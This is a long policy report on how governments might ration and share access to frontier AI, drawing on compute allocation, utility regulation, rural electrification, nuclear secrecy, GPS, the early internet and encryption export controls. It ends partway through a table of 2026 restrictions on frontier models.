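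Awards from the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot suggest that prominent researchers have less to gain from capturing public computing time when the amounts are small. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes awards of computing time to doctoral students at the University of Utah and to David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and received 5,000 hours. Baker was already well known, but his 5,000 hours did not take the place of many students.

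First come, first served favours people who are ready to apply at once, even though it looks neutral. An EU call for small companies working on generative AI reached its limit of 250 proposals in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. Experts then reviewed the proposals, but a company that needed two days to write one would have been too late.

### From research projects to everyday questions

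If a government owned a frontier model and let the public use it, a panel couldn't review every question, but experts could approve a hospital or research team once and give it an allowance for the year. AI companies already run schemes like this for scientists. *After the Award* (2026), a study of academic access to frontier AI, covered ten programmes. OpenAI or Anthropic ran six, and NAIRR was the only national public programme.

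Everyone else would need an automatic rule. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* suggests dividing inference with formulas that engineers use to share capacity in communications networks, such as max-min, proportional and weighted fairness.

Suppose a public model has 800 units of computing available in a busy minute. Each resident's question uses one unit, and a clinic's AI agent uses four units to sort each patient referral. The residents and the clinic both want more computing than is available.

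| Formula | Residents' questions | Clinic's referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min fairness | 160 | 160 |
| Proportional fairness | 400 | 100 |
| Weighted proportional fairness, clinic counts three times | 200 | 150 |

If a clinic and another group share a public computer, and each of the clinic's answers takes four times as much computing, the split depends on the definition of fairness. Max-min fairness maximizes the number of answers for whichever group gets fewer. Both groups then get the same number, but the clinic uses four-fifths of the computing. Proportional fairness maximizes the product of the two groups' numbers of answers, which gives each group half of the computing. Officials can also give the clinic more weight, such as three times the other group's. The formula doesn't determine whether three is the right weight, and every group would have a reason to argue that it deserves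 extra weight.

Zachariadis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the software that orders jobs on supercomputers. They tested many settings in simulations, and none was best for speed, fairness and keeping the machine busy all at once. They also warn that people will exaggerate if the system lets them declare how urgent their own work is. A public model could avoid some of this by verifying once that a user who claims to be a clinic is one. It would also have to limit each resident to one account, or heavy users would open more.

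Putting short requests first is a simpler rule that would probably carry over well to public AI. In one of the simulations, on a crowded supercomputer, it cut the average wait from 113 minutes under first come, first served to 81 and made waits much more even between users. Some supercomputer jobs take hours, but the same logic applies when someone's quick question is stuck behind an agent planning a holiday. On a real workload that used only about a quarter of the machine, every rule gave short waits, so a public model might need to ration only at busy times and could be close to unlimited at night.

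Short waits don't guarantee that urgent work finishes in time, though. In another simulation, where each of 500 jobs had a deadline, first come, first served met only 341 deadlines. A schedule planned with complete advance information met all 500, but its average wait was about twice as long. No real system has that information, so a public model would need some spare capacity for work that can't wait, such as a hospital's.

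Fees and credits would also transfer easily. A government could copy EuroHPC and sell up to a fifth of the model's capacity to companies at market prices to help pay for the free service. It could give each resident a monthly allowance of credits, similar to the vouchers South Korea's president has suggested for AI for All. With ACCESS-style exchange rates, people, rather than the operator, could choose between many answers from a small model and a few from the strongest one.

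A rule giving the government priority would be the easiest to copy and to abuse. Ministries would be among the model's heaviest users, and an official could describe almost any task as important to national security. A fixed cap on the government's share of computing time would limit the abuse. The government could exceed the cap in a declared emergency, as long as it later published how much capacity it had taken and for how long.

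## Could AI be supplied to everyone the way electricity is?

Some of the rules that brought electricity to almost every American home could work for AI, but the whole system probably could not. Electricity customers usually have one local supplier, which sells the same product to everybody, while AI users can choose among several companies, whose models differ and go out of date within months. The lending and priority rules that brought power to farms would be easier to apply to AI, because they don't depend on a monopoly.

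### The rules utilities follow

A utility supplies something like power or water over a network. Governments usually require it to provide universal service, which means supplying everyone in its area at regulated prices, including people who are costly to reach.

The duty to serve stops a utility from turning away unwanted customers. The Northwest Power Act of 1980, for example, requires the federal agency that sells power from the region's dams to offer it to every eligible public body and cooperative that asks. Price regulation stops a utility from avoiding that duty by charging more than people can pay. A regulator normally adds up the year's running costs, the wear on the equipment and a fair return on the money invested in it, then sets prices to bring in that total. Utilities also may not discriminate unjustly. They can charge a factory and a household different rates because supplying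 them costs different amounts, but they must charge similar households the same.

Remote customers would still face very high bills if each paid for their own line, so utilities also rely on cross-subsidy. *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) quotes a 1925 trade publication's estimate that a mile of line served 50 to 200 customers in a city and three in the country. Suppose a company builds ten miles of line in a town, with 100 customers a mile, and ten miles in the country, with three. At $825 a mile, the line costs $8.25 per customer in town and $275 per customer in the country. If everyone pays the same, each customer pays about $16, which is nearly $8 more than the line costs for a town customer and about $259 less for a country customer.

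A rival that served only the town could charge $8.25 and take all the customers who pay for the subsidy. Governments therefore often give a utility a monopoly over its area in return for accepting the duty to serve.

### Public bodies first

In the 1930s the US government built large dams in the Tennessee Valley and the Pacific Northwest and had to decide who would get the electricity. Congress gave preference to public bodies, such as cities and counties, and to cooperatives, which are nonprofits owned by their customers. GAO's *The Evolution of Preference in Marketing Federal Power* (2001) explains that these buyers would pass on cheap power without adding a profit and carry it to remote areas. They would also keep private companies from monopolising a public resource, and their rates would give the public a yardstick for judging private companies' prices.

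The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933, had to put households and farms ahead of industry. Under the U.S. Code, it was to sell to factories mainly to keep its generators in steady use and earn revenue that would hold household rates down. Its contracts with private companies that resold power for profit had to let it cancel on five years' notice if public buyers needed the supply.

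In 1937 Congress went further for the Bonneville Dam on the Columbia River, because many nearby communities had no public body ready to buy its power. The U.S. Code reserved at least half of the electricity for public bodies and cooperatives until 1942 and let the government sell any unclaimed part of that share only temporarily. It also gave people time to hold elections, set up a public utility and raise money. After 1942, public applicants would still take priority over private ones when their applications conflicted.

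Preference applies only when there isn't enough power for everyone who wants it, and courts have held that no individual town or cooperative is entitled to a share. Location can also outweigh public ownership. GAO notes that a private utility in the Pacific Northwest comes ahead of a public one in the Pacific Southwest for Bonneville's power. A government that shared out AI this way would probably serve domestic companies before foreign hospitals.

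### Lending to farmers

Farms could not use cheap power from a dam unless a power line reached them. Before 1935, a farmer who wanted a line usually had to pay $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to have it built, according to *Rural Lines—USA*, an official history by the Rural Electrification Administration (REA). President Roosevelt created the REA in 1935 to lend money for rural lines. Private utilities asked for the funds, but their plan exceeded the $100 million budget and would not have reached enough people, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. A committee of the companies told the REA that rural electrification was "a social rather than an economic problem".

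The REA lent mostly to cooperatives instead. Farmers paid $5 each to join, elected directors and mapped their own routes, and the agency was likely to approve a loan if they could sign up three members for each mile of line. Its engineers used stronger wire that needed fewer poles, and by 1939 its borrowers were building lines for less than $825 a mile. Each year, the agency had to divide half of its loan money among the states according to how many unconnected farms each had.

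| Date | Farms with mains electricity |
|---|---|
| January 1925 | 3.2% |
| January 1930 | 9.0% |
| January 1935 | 10.9% |
| January 1940 | 26.2% |
| January 1944 | 41.9% |
| June 1950 | More than 77% |
| June 1953 | More than 90% |
| June 1957 | 95% |

The figures up to 1944 come from a 1945 report by the U.S. Department of Agriculture, and the later ones from the REA. Wartime shortages stopped most construction in 1942. Low population density is part of the explanation for the slow start before 1935, but not all of it. By 1935, electricity had reached 85 per cent of farms in Denmark and about 95 per cent in France, which are much more densely settled than the United States.

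About 1.8 million American farms gained electricity between 1935 and 1944. REA-financed lines served 889,000 farms by the middle of 1944, so the programme directly accounts for roughly half of the increase. Private companies built many of the other lines, some of them because cooperatives had begun to compete with them.

By September 1980 the agency had lent or guaranteed $35.5 billion and lost only $44,478 to defaults. But it subsidised borrowers by usually charging them 5 per cent interest when the government was paying about twice that to borrow.

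### What the electricity was worth

Lewis and Severnini studied more than 600 large power plants that opened between 1930 and 1960. They compared rural counties that were closer to a new plant, and so got electricity sooner, with similar counties that were farther away. The comparison is fair only if expected growth in the nearby countryside did not influence where companies built. That seems likely, since a typical plant produced about ten times as much electricity as all its potential rural customers could have used.

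Farmland and house prices rose in the counties that got power early, but local incomes barely changed. From those price changes, Lewis and Severnini estimated that the average rural household would have given up 24 per cent of its annual income for electricity. The benefits exceeded the cost of building lines even where there were fewer than four farms a mile. Much of the value came from having electric light and running water at home, which income statistics do not include. The benefits of giving everyone AI could be hard to see in those statistics too.

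By 2000, counties that got electricity early had 15 per cent more people than similar counties that got it later. This finding is less relevant to AI, because the early counties gained partly from their head start, and a national AI service that opened everywhere on the same day would not give any county that advantage.

Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied the TVA's effects on the region's economy by comparing its counties with those that six similar authorities would have covered. Congress considered these authorities but never approved them, so the comparison counties show roughly what might have happened in the Tennessee Valley without the TVA. The TVA's counties gained jobs in both farming and manufacturing up to 1960. Federal subsidies then shrank, and over the next 40 years the farming gains disappeared while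 manufacturing kept growing faster than in the comparison counties.

Kline and Moretti put the long-run benefits of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) at $23.8 billion and its costs at $17.3 billion. The benefits came from a 0.3 per cent rise in national manufacturing productivity. Factories in the valley also gained from being near each other, but losses elsewhere in the country cancelled out that gain. The TVA built roads and a shipping canal as well as dams, so these estimates cannot isolate the effect of electricity. The economist Carl Kitchens found in 2014 that TVA electrification itself had no significant effect on productivity in farming or manufacturing.

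Rural families also needed wiring and appliances before they could use electricity. The REA lent money for both and sent a travelling show around 20 states to demonstrate electric stoves and farm equipment. Lewis and Severnini attribute part of the gains to cheap loans for home improvements. People who have never used AI may likewise need a suitable device and someone to show them what it can do, which a free account doesn't provide.

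### Who went without

The first cooperatives had to repay their loans, so they left out farms too far from the line. When one in Georgia told a farmer that an extension to his house would cost $165, he spent $50 to roll the house across the fields until it was near the line. The Rural Electrification Administration did not make borrowers promise to serve their whole area until 1950, 15 years after the programme began. In 1968 it approved the loan that brought electricity to 59 remote Alaskan villages for the first time.

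The TVA's dams forced an estimated 15,000 families to move. The agency helped them look for new homes and offered landowners market prices, but most of the families were tenants. *The Socioeconomic Effects of Forced Displacement* (Harris and Van Leeuwen, 2025) compares displaced people in Alabama with others in the same counties. Displaced men were more likely to have a job, though often an unskilled one, and displaced families paid higher rents. The study could follow at most about a quarter of the displaced people to 1940, and those it could trace earlier tended to be better off and white, so it may miss the worst outcomes.

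Black families often got less from public power. TVA officials kept them out of Norris, the model town the agency built near one of its dams, according to Loyola University Chicago's *New Town of Norris*. Cooperatives could also exclude people from control. In the 1990s Southern Changes' *A Question of Power* described one in Greenwood, Mississippi, where about 40 per cent of residents in its area were Black but the whole board was white. Board members had repeatedly reappointed themselves without an election and had a history of charging households more than twice the rate that large farmers paid for irrigation. The REA's model state law had exempted cooperatives from outside regulation because their customers owned them, but ownership doesn't protect customers who don't get a vote.

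### Proposals to run AI as a utility

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose full public ownership of the two companies if investors lose faith in them. The research side would become something like the national laboratories. Local or regional bodies would run the computers that answer people's questions, under strict rules on fees, much as public power and water utilities operate. Investors had not lost faith by December 2026, when OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a higher valuation than in March.

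A government could instead start its own AI service and leave private companies alone. Vincent and colleagues compare this "public option" to public banking and argue that it could set a minimum standard of service and make it harder for a dominant company to exploit its customers. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for such services, wants essential AI tools to be free or available at cost to everyone. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, published on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Sanders urged Canada to build a public model. One of their reasons was that elected governments, not companies, should decide who gets access when demand exceeds capacity.

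The lightest approach would keep AI companies private but impose a utility's duties on them. A regulator would approve Anthropic's prices, for instance, and the company could not refuse an ordinary customer. Vincent and colleagues point out that this would give officials no experience building AI. The approach also wouldn't help people abroad, because a utility's duty covers only its own service area.

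### How AI differs from electricity

Electricity is uniform, so a regulator that sets its price settles most of what the customer gets. An AI company could obey a price limit and still cut its costs by sending more questions to a smaller model. KT already chooses between light and strong models in its part of South Korea's free service, though it does so for efficiency. An AI regulator would also have to set standards for accuracy and speed, and revise them with each generation of models. Small differences between models matter more when an agent has to complete a long task, though for everyday questions Schneier and Sanders may be right that the best models perform so similarly that they are "basically commodities".

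The electricity grid is a natural monopoly, meaning one company can supply everyone more cheaply than two. A second set of wires down the same street would nearly double the cost without giving anyone more electricity. Training an AI model is similar in one respect, since several companies each spend heavily to build much the same thing. Using the model to answer questions is different, because two companies with 50,000 processors each can serve about as many people as one with 100,000.

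Supporters of public AI disagree about where the market is heading. The Public AI Network expects a few companies to lock customers in and then raise prices. Schneier and Sanders see leading companies struggling to make money because open-weight competitors are only months behind. This second view fits 2026 better, when several developers were competing closely and prices were falling. A monopoly could still emerge later, but a regulator that imposed one now would remove the competition that keeps prices down.

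AI models also become outdated much faster than power stations wear out. Suppose a regulator allows an 8 per cent return on a $1 billion power station that lasts 40 years. In the first year, customers pay $105 million, made up of $25 million for depreciation and $80 million for the return. If a $1 billion AI model lasts only a year, they must pay $1.08 billion, about ten times as much. If a better model appeared after six months, many customers would leave, and the company could not recover the rest of its investment through regulated prices. The law requires Bonneville to reconsider its rates at least every five years, by which time an AI model would be several generations old.

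Demand for electricity is fairly steady over the year, although it has not always been easy to predict. In a 1920s trial at Red Wing, Minnesota, farms used 50 per cent more electricity than planners had expected. Demand for AI is harder to forecast because one person can set an agent working for hours, and a new model can change what people ask for. But some AI work can wait until night, unlike lighting, which people need immediately.

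Unlike an electric utility, an AI provider sometimes has to ask what a customer plans to do with its service, since a model might help a user break into computer systems or make a dangerous substance. A duty to serve would therefore need exceptions, and whoever decided them would have considerable power. The TVA's rule against discrimination "between consumers of the same class" suggests a partial answer. A regulator could treat vetted security researchers as a separate class and give all of them the same access, though companies would then dispute who belonged in it.

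Enforcing the exceptions might mean reading people's conversations. Schneier and Sanders write that OpenAI had flagged violent messages from the person who later carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but turned down employees who wanted to alert the police. A government that ran its own chatbot would have to decide when to pass such messages to its police, which would make many people less candid with it.

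### An electric cooperative for AI

The REA's approach avoids many of these problems because it doesn't need a monopoly or a price regulator. A government could lend money to towns, library systems or cooperatives to run open-weight models for their members. It could also sell time on its own computers at cost, giving these groups preference over companies when the computers were full. As at Bonneville, it could reserve a share for communities that needed time to organise.

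The South Korean government's plans for 2027 give a rough idea of the cost. It expects to spend 170 billion won (about $116 million) renting enough processors for ten million people, or about $12 per person. At that rate, a cooperative with 10,000 members would need two processors and pay about $116,000 a year for them. Hiring one engineer could double that cost, so small cooperatives would probably have to share staff. Heavy use of agents would also raise the cost.

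The loans would have to work differently from the REA's. A cooperative could take 25 years to repay the cost of a power line because the line would still be useful at the end. Processors last perhaps five years, so yearly repayments would be much higher for each dollar borrowed. Members of an AI cooperative could also leave for ChatGPT at any time, while most farmers had no other electricity supplier.

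### Politics and competition

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government ownership of AI and closer forms of public control. It argues that officials would decide which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and that companies would put their effort into pleasing politicians. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned in 1971 that regulators responsible for keeping a service going come to protect the companies that provide it. Kahn later ran the agency that controlled American airline routes and fares, and concluded that abolishing it was the best way to help passengers.

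AI also differs from electricity because a chatbot's answers can favour a political party, and R Street worries about government influence over that speech. The Trump administration has already used its special rights in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and R Street expects similar pressure over what AI models may say.

Supporters can reply that a public option would compete with private companies rather than replace them. Anyone who distrusted the government's chatbot could use another one, and a company with a better idea could still build it. Rural electrification supports this reply, because private companies extended their own lines after cooperatives appeared. But some built "spite lines" through the best part of a planned cooperative's area to take the customers who would be cheapest to serve. Private AI companies could do the same to a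 public service by competing for light users, leaving it with heavy users and speakers of small languages, who cost more to serve. The public service would then need a permanent subsidy.

The reply is less convincing about speech, since a popular government chatbot could influence many people even if they had alternatives. Local cooperatives that chose their own models would reduce that risk, because no single official could change all of their answers. The reply also doesn't justify the plan to nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic, which would turn two of the strongest private competitors into government agencies. Schneier and Sanders also want to limit the computing used for training according to its cost and public benefit. That could save money, but it would give officials the power over the pace of innovation that R Street fears.

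## Who got to use technologies that defence budgets paid for?

Civilians eventually got to use most defence-funded technologies, though often decades later, and the armed forces usually kept something better for themselves. Governments at first kept most people from using nuclear energy, satellite navigation and the computer network that became the internet, whereas rural electrification was for households from the start. Governments also tried to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad.

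### Nuclear energy

During the Second World War, the United States built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme run by the US Army. Britain agreed to pool its own research with the American work. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) stated that the two countries would avoid building the same expensive plants twice, and acknowledged that the United States was bearing far more of the cost.

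British and American scientists working on the same problem could share everything, but a joint committee had to approve any sharing of information about the design and operation of large plants. Prime Minister Winston Churchill also gave up any claim to industrial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum from the early 1950s, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

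In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed that full collaboration on atomic energy, including for commercial purposes, would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt died the following April, and the American officials responsible had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

Their successors signed another promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. Prime Minister Clement Attlee took this to include help with building reactors. President Harry Truman replied that it covered only basic science and that he had understood it that way when he signed.

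Congress then created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission through the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Commission owned every plant that could produce enough material for a bomb, along with all the fissionable material in the country, such as plutonium. No private person could own fissionable material, and the Commission could not share information about industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed.

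State ownership still allowed some access to outputs. The Commission could give researchers and doctors small amounts of fissionable material, as long as nobody received enough for a weapon. It could also distribute radioactive by-products from its reactors, with preference for research and medical treatment. A hospital could treat patients with a radioactive isotope without having access to the reactor that made it. An international fuel bank later applied the same approach to whole countries.

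The Act's most unusual invention was "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the Commission decided that publication was safe. Officials normally have to decide to classify information, but restricted data is "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists (Quist, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*), even if a private person produces it without government money. In principle, a physicist could write down a new design at home and have no legal right to keep the notes.

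Congress made the category so broad partly because nobody could find a workable line between basic science and the related technical information. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft would have restricted only the technical information. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 also strengthened the case for secrecy.

The Commission also restricted people who did not work for it. In 1950, *Scientific American* destroyed 3,000 printed copies after the Commission objected to parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on enriching uranium at the Commission's request. The government went to court only once against someone who refused. In 1979, it won a temporary order that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

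Britain still had some leverage, because the two countries were splitting new uranium ore equally. By 1947 Britain had far more than it needed, while the American programme was running short. In January 1948 Britain accepted a deal that gave the United States most of the ore in return for an exchange of information in nine areas. Arneson reports that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted, mainly because of the 1946 Act.

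Nuclear secrecy gave the United States less protection as other countries caught up. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. American companies also wanted to build nuclear power stations, and President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to offer peaceful nuclear technology to friendly countries. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let companies own reactors under licence, but the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. From April 1955, companies could apply for permits to see restricted data useful for civilian business.

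Britain regained access to American weapons information in 1958, having lost it despite contributing to the wartime project. By then it had shown it could build the weapons itself by testing a hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union had alarmed Washington by launching Sputnik, the first satellite. Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and the two governments signed a defence agreement that July.

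### GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites whose radio signals let a receiver work out its position. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Many accounts say that President Ronald Reagan opened GPS to civilians after this. Two weeks after the attack, the White House (1983) offered to let civilian aircraft use GPS once it was working, which it expected to be in 1988.

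Civilian use of GPS was part of the plan from the beginning. In April 1973, a deputy secretary of defence told the programme's designers to consider civilian needs, according to The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS*. The project's 1974 plan included an unencrypted signal for both military and civilian users. Weeden (2025), a space policy analyst, found no written order that changed the programme after the shootdown, but officials cited the statement for years afterwards when they argued with the military over civilian access.

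Civilians got a less accurate GPS service than soldiers. The military added a random error to the public signal, called Selective Availability, so that enemies could not use it for accurate attacks. In the mid-1990s, a civilian could locate a point to within about 100 metres, while a military receiver with the right encryption keys could remove the error and get within about 21 metres, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995). This is perhaps the clearest historical example of tiered access, since everyone used the same satellites but only people with the keys could get the more accurate service.

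Users soon found ways to get better accuracy from the weaker tier. A receiver at a precisely known location can measure the error in the signal and broadcast a correction to others nearby. The US Coast Guard ran a network that did this for ships, and the Department of Transportation began building a satellite version for aircraft. Both were spending public money to remove an error that another part of the government was spending money to add. The military also switched the error off for a time around the 1991 Gulf War, when many of its own troops had only civilian receivers.

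After almost a year of argument between departments, President Bill Clinton's administration decided in March 1996 to stop degrading civilian GPS signals within ten years. The delay gave the Defense Department time to develop ways of blocking GPS in a particular area. By 2000 it had shown it could do this, and the secretary of defence recommended ending the degradation early, as Clinton (2000) explained in *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*. The degradation ended a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on 2 May.

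GPS receivers around the world became more accurate within minutes, without any modification, when the US government turned off Selective Availability, which had deliberately degraded the civilian signal. At a station in Kentucky, 95 per cent of readings fell within 45.0 metres of its position the day before the change, according to *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*. Two days later, 95 per cent fell within 6.3 metres, which made the area where a user might be about 50 times smaller. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, so that a future president could not simply turn it back on.

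The military still has its own encrypted signals. The newest, M-code, lets American forces block the civilian signal over a battlefield while they keep using their own. The gap in accuracy between military and civilian signals has largely closed, but civilian signals are less reliable because they are much easier to jam or imitate. In 2024, false GPS signals affected more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly in or near war zones. American export rules restrict sales of commercial receivers that are better protected against these attacks.

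Some defence officials also considered civilians "free riders" and wanted to charge them. The government never did, largely because fees would have discouraged use and given other countries a reason to build their own systems. American officials also saw a strategic advantage in making the free signal so good that the whole world relied on a system the United States controlled. The European Union still went ahead with its own system, Galileo, and Weeden found that American attempts to dissuade the Europeans only increased their support for it. In 2004, the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals compatible and free, and many phones now use several countries' satellites at once.

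*Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019) estimated that GPS was worth $1.4 trillion to the American private sector between 1984 and 2017, compared with the alternatives people would otherwise have used. The figure is only a rough order of magnitude. Most of the benefit came after 2010, so the effect of the decision in 2000 can't be separated from that of smartphones. Officials in 1996 could not have known what they were holding back. A study that year forecast a $9 billion American GPS industry by the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Military Satellite System Vital to U.S. Economy, Study Says*.

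### From ARPANET to the internet

ARPANET, the Defense Department's experimental computer network, made its first connections in 1969. Defence policy limited its use to government agencies and their contractors. In 1983 a connection cost about $110,000 a year, according to Landweber (2012), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Computer science departments without a defence contract could not join even if they had the money.

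Landweber and three colleagues started planning an alternative, CSNET, in 1979. In 1981 the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave them $5 million over five years. CSNET's cheapest service, which relayed email over telephone lines, cost a department about $9,000 a year, less than a tenth of the price of ARPANET. A fuller connection through a commercial network cost about $20,000. ARPA, the defence agency behind ARPANET, agreed to let CSNET approve new sites, including some abroad, to connect to ARPANET. By 1986 CSNET had 165 member groups and more than 50,000 users, and member fees covered its costs.

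NSF then built a larger network, NSFNET, to link its supercomputer centres with universities. Regional networks could use its central part, the backbone, for free, but only for traffic that supported research and education. Commercial traffic could have overloaded it, and a subsidised network could have taken customers from private carriers.

Kahin (1990) noted in *Commercialization of the Internet*, his report on a Harvard workshop, that the free backbone also made it less attractive for companies to build their own. NSF had less financial influence than its rules suggested, because it paid less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million. The state of Michigan, IBM and the telephone company MCI covered the rest.

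The ban on commercial traffic weakened gradually. In 1988, MCI's commercial email service got permission to connect to the internet, and others had followed by 1989, according to the Computer History Museum's *Internet History of 1980s*. NSF reworded its policy in 1990. Curran (2015), who worked for a network provider at the time, recalled in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic* that the provider then stopped asking new customers to explain their research or educational purpose. In 1992 Congress changed the law so that NSF's network could carry much more commercial traffic.

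Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking division, distinguished between commercialisation, which lets companies use a public network, and privatisation, which ends the government's role in paying for it. NSF did both. It paid for exchange points where private networks could connect to one another, and helped regional networks pay for their new connections. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) reports that all the regional networks missed the original deadline of 31 October 1994. NSF closed the backbone on 30 April 1995.

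After the handover, anyone could buy a connection, but not necessarily at a reasonable price. Kahin had warned that companies would first serve big cities with many research laboratories, and suggested directing subsidies to thinly populated regions. He also considered giving researchers or universities vouchers to spend on the network of their choice, an idea similar to one South Korea's president proposed for AI.

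### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1990s, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, but companies often preferred to sell one weaker product everywhere.

Software that companies could export easily typically used 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible combinations, few enough for computers to try one by one. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, used spare computers to break a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so nobody could come close to breaking the 128-bit keys in the American version this way.

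In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, worked out how two people could communicate secretly without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the same basic idea in 1976, and it became the foundation of secure online shopping and banking. British taxpayers had paid for the original discovery, but the public benefited only because researchers outside GCHQ rediscovered it.

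In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which quickly spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, because the export rules covered software but not printed books, his supporters published PGP's code as a book, which people overseas could scan back into a computer.

Software companies also complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors that could offer stronger encryption. The government moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient export rules in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing encryption code violated free speech, although it later withdrew the ruling to hear the case again. In January 2000, the government let companies sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most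 countries after a technical review. Intelligence agencies still keep some of their own methods secret.

### Which of these conditions apply to AI?

The table compares each technology at a turning point with AI today.

| Technology | Who else could supply it? | Cost of one more user | What could the state still control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy, 1946 | Nobody yet | High | Materials, plants and information |
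| GPS, 2000 | Russia, with Europe planning its own system | Nothing | Its encrypted signals, and civilian reception in a chosen area |
| Internet backbone, 1995 | Private carriers | Some network capacity | Very little of who could connect |
| Encryption, 2000 | Programmers in many countries | Almost nothing | Its own secret methods |
| Hosted frontier AI, 2026 | Several companies | Computing for every answer | Companies and data centres within its borders |
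| Open-weight AI, 2026 | Anyone with a copy and enough computers | Computing, which the user can supply | Very little after release |

AI has developed in the opposite order from nuclear energy. In 1946, the US government already had the bomb, the plants and most of the experts, so a monopoly mainly kept newcomers out. Private companies built today's frontier models, and a very large number of people already use them. An AI Manhattan Project would have to take that access away or let the public keep it. Civil demand for GPS took years to build up, but AI's existing users would strongly oppose losing access from the first day.

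Independent rediscovery is also much easier, since several companies have similar models and open-weight developers are only months behind. A rule that made AI research secret from birth would run into the unclear boundary between basic science and dangerous detail, which defeated McMahon's first draft. It would also come after decades of open publication. In *The Progressive* case, the government had little left to protect once somebody else had published the information, which suggests how such a rule could fail.

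The comparison with encryption has limits, because PGP ran on a home computer, while the strongest AI models need large data centres of advanced processors. Governments can find and regulate data centres much more easily than copies of a program. In this respect hosted frontier AI is closer to nuclear energy. A government could probably restrict the best models for a while, but it could not stop people from using weaker ones.

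A short delay could also matter more for AI than it did for GPS. Civilians had a degraded signal for most of the 1990s, then got nearly full accuracy from the same satellites. A frontier model, however, may be out of date within months. If the government held back each new model for six months, the public could be permanently one generation behind.

Officials were more willing to open access when they had a narrower way of dealing with the danger. The Defense Department gave up Selective Availability, the worldwide GPS error, after it learned to block the signal locally, and the 1954 Act relied on safeguards to stop reactor fuel from going into bombs. Selective Availability could not single out an enemy, so it made the signal worse for everyone. The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 had a similar effect on Anthropic's customers. If AI companies could reliably verify users' identities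 and detect dangerous requests, governments would have less reason to use such blunt restrictions, but no such controls exist for weights people have already downloaded.

Cutting off other countries can also encourage them to build their own systems. Britain built its own atomic bomb after the United States cut it off in 1946, and Europe launched Galileo after the United States blocked its attempts to join GPS. Exclusion may not have been the main cause in either case, since Britain and Europe had other reasons to want independence. But a government that wants foreigners to keep relying on its AI models would risk this outcome by suddenly withdrawing them.

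A disaster could strengthen the argument for either widening or restricting access to AI. Flight 007 strengthened the argument for sharing GPS because better navigation might have prevented the disaster. A disaster that a restricted AI model could have prevented, such as an attack on hospitals whose staff had no access to the best defensive tools, would be closer to the GPS case and would support wider access. If a widely available model helped cause a disaster, that would support restricting access.

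CSNET is the most practical example to follow for AI that a defence ministry pays for. A civilian agency with a modest budget won the right to approve new users on a network the military had paid for, and it offered a cheaper version to people who could not afford the full service. The arrangement for GPS was weaker. From 1996, a board led jointly by the Defense and Transportation departments gave civilian users a voice, but the Defense Department still controlled the budget and moved slowly on decisions it disliked. A civilian agency that shared control of a military AI model would probably need its own computing budget as well as a seat on the board.

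## How do governments decide who may use frontier models they do not own?

In 2026 the US government influenced who could use several frontier models that it had not funded and did not own, mainly by asking their developers to hold them back. Only the June directive that shut down Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a legal order. The table lists the year's main restrictions, including one that Anthropic chose for itself.

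| Restriction | Legal basis | Who had access | How long it lasted | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | None (the company's choice) | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Two months, until the public version, Fable 5 | Attackers could use it to find software flaws |
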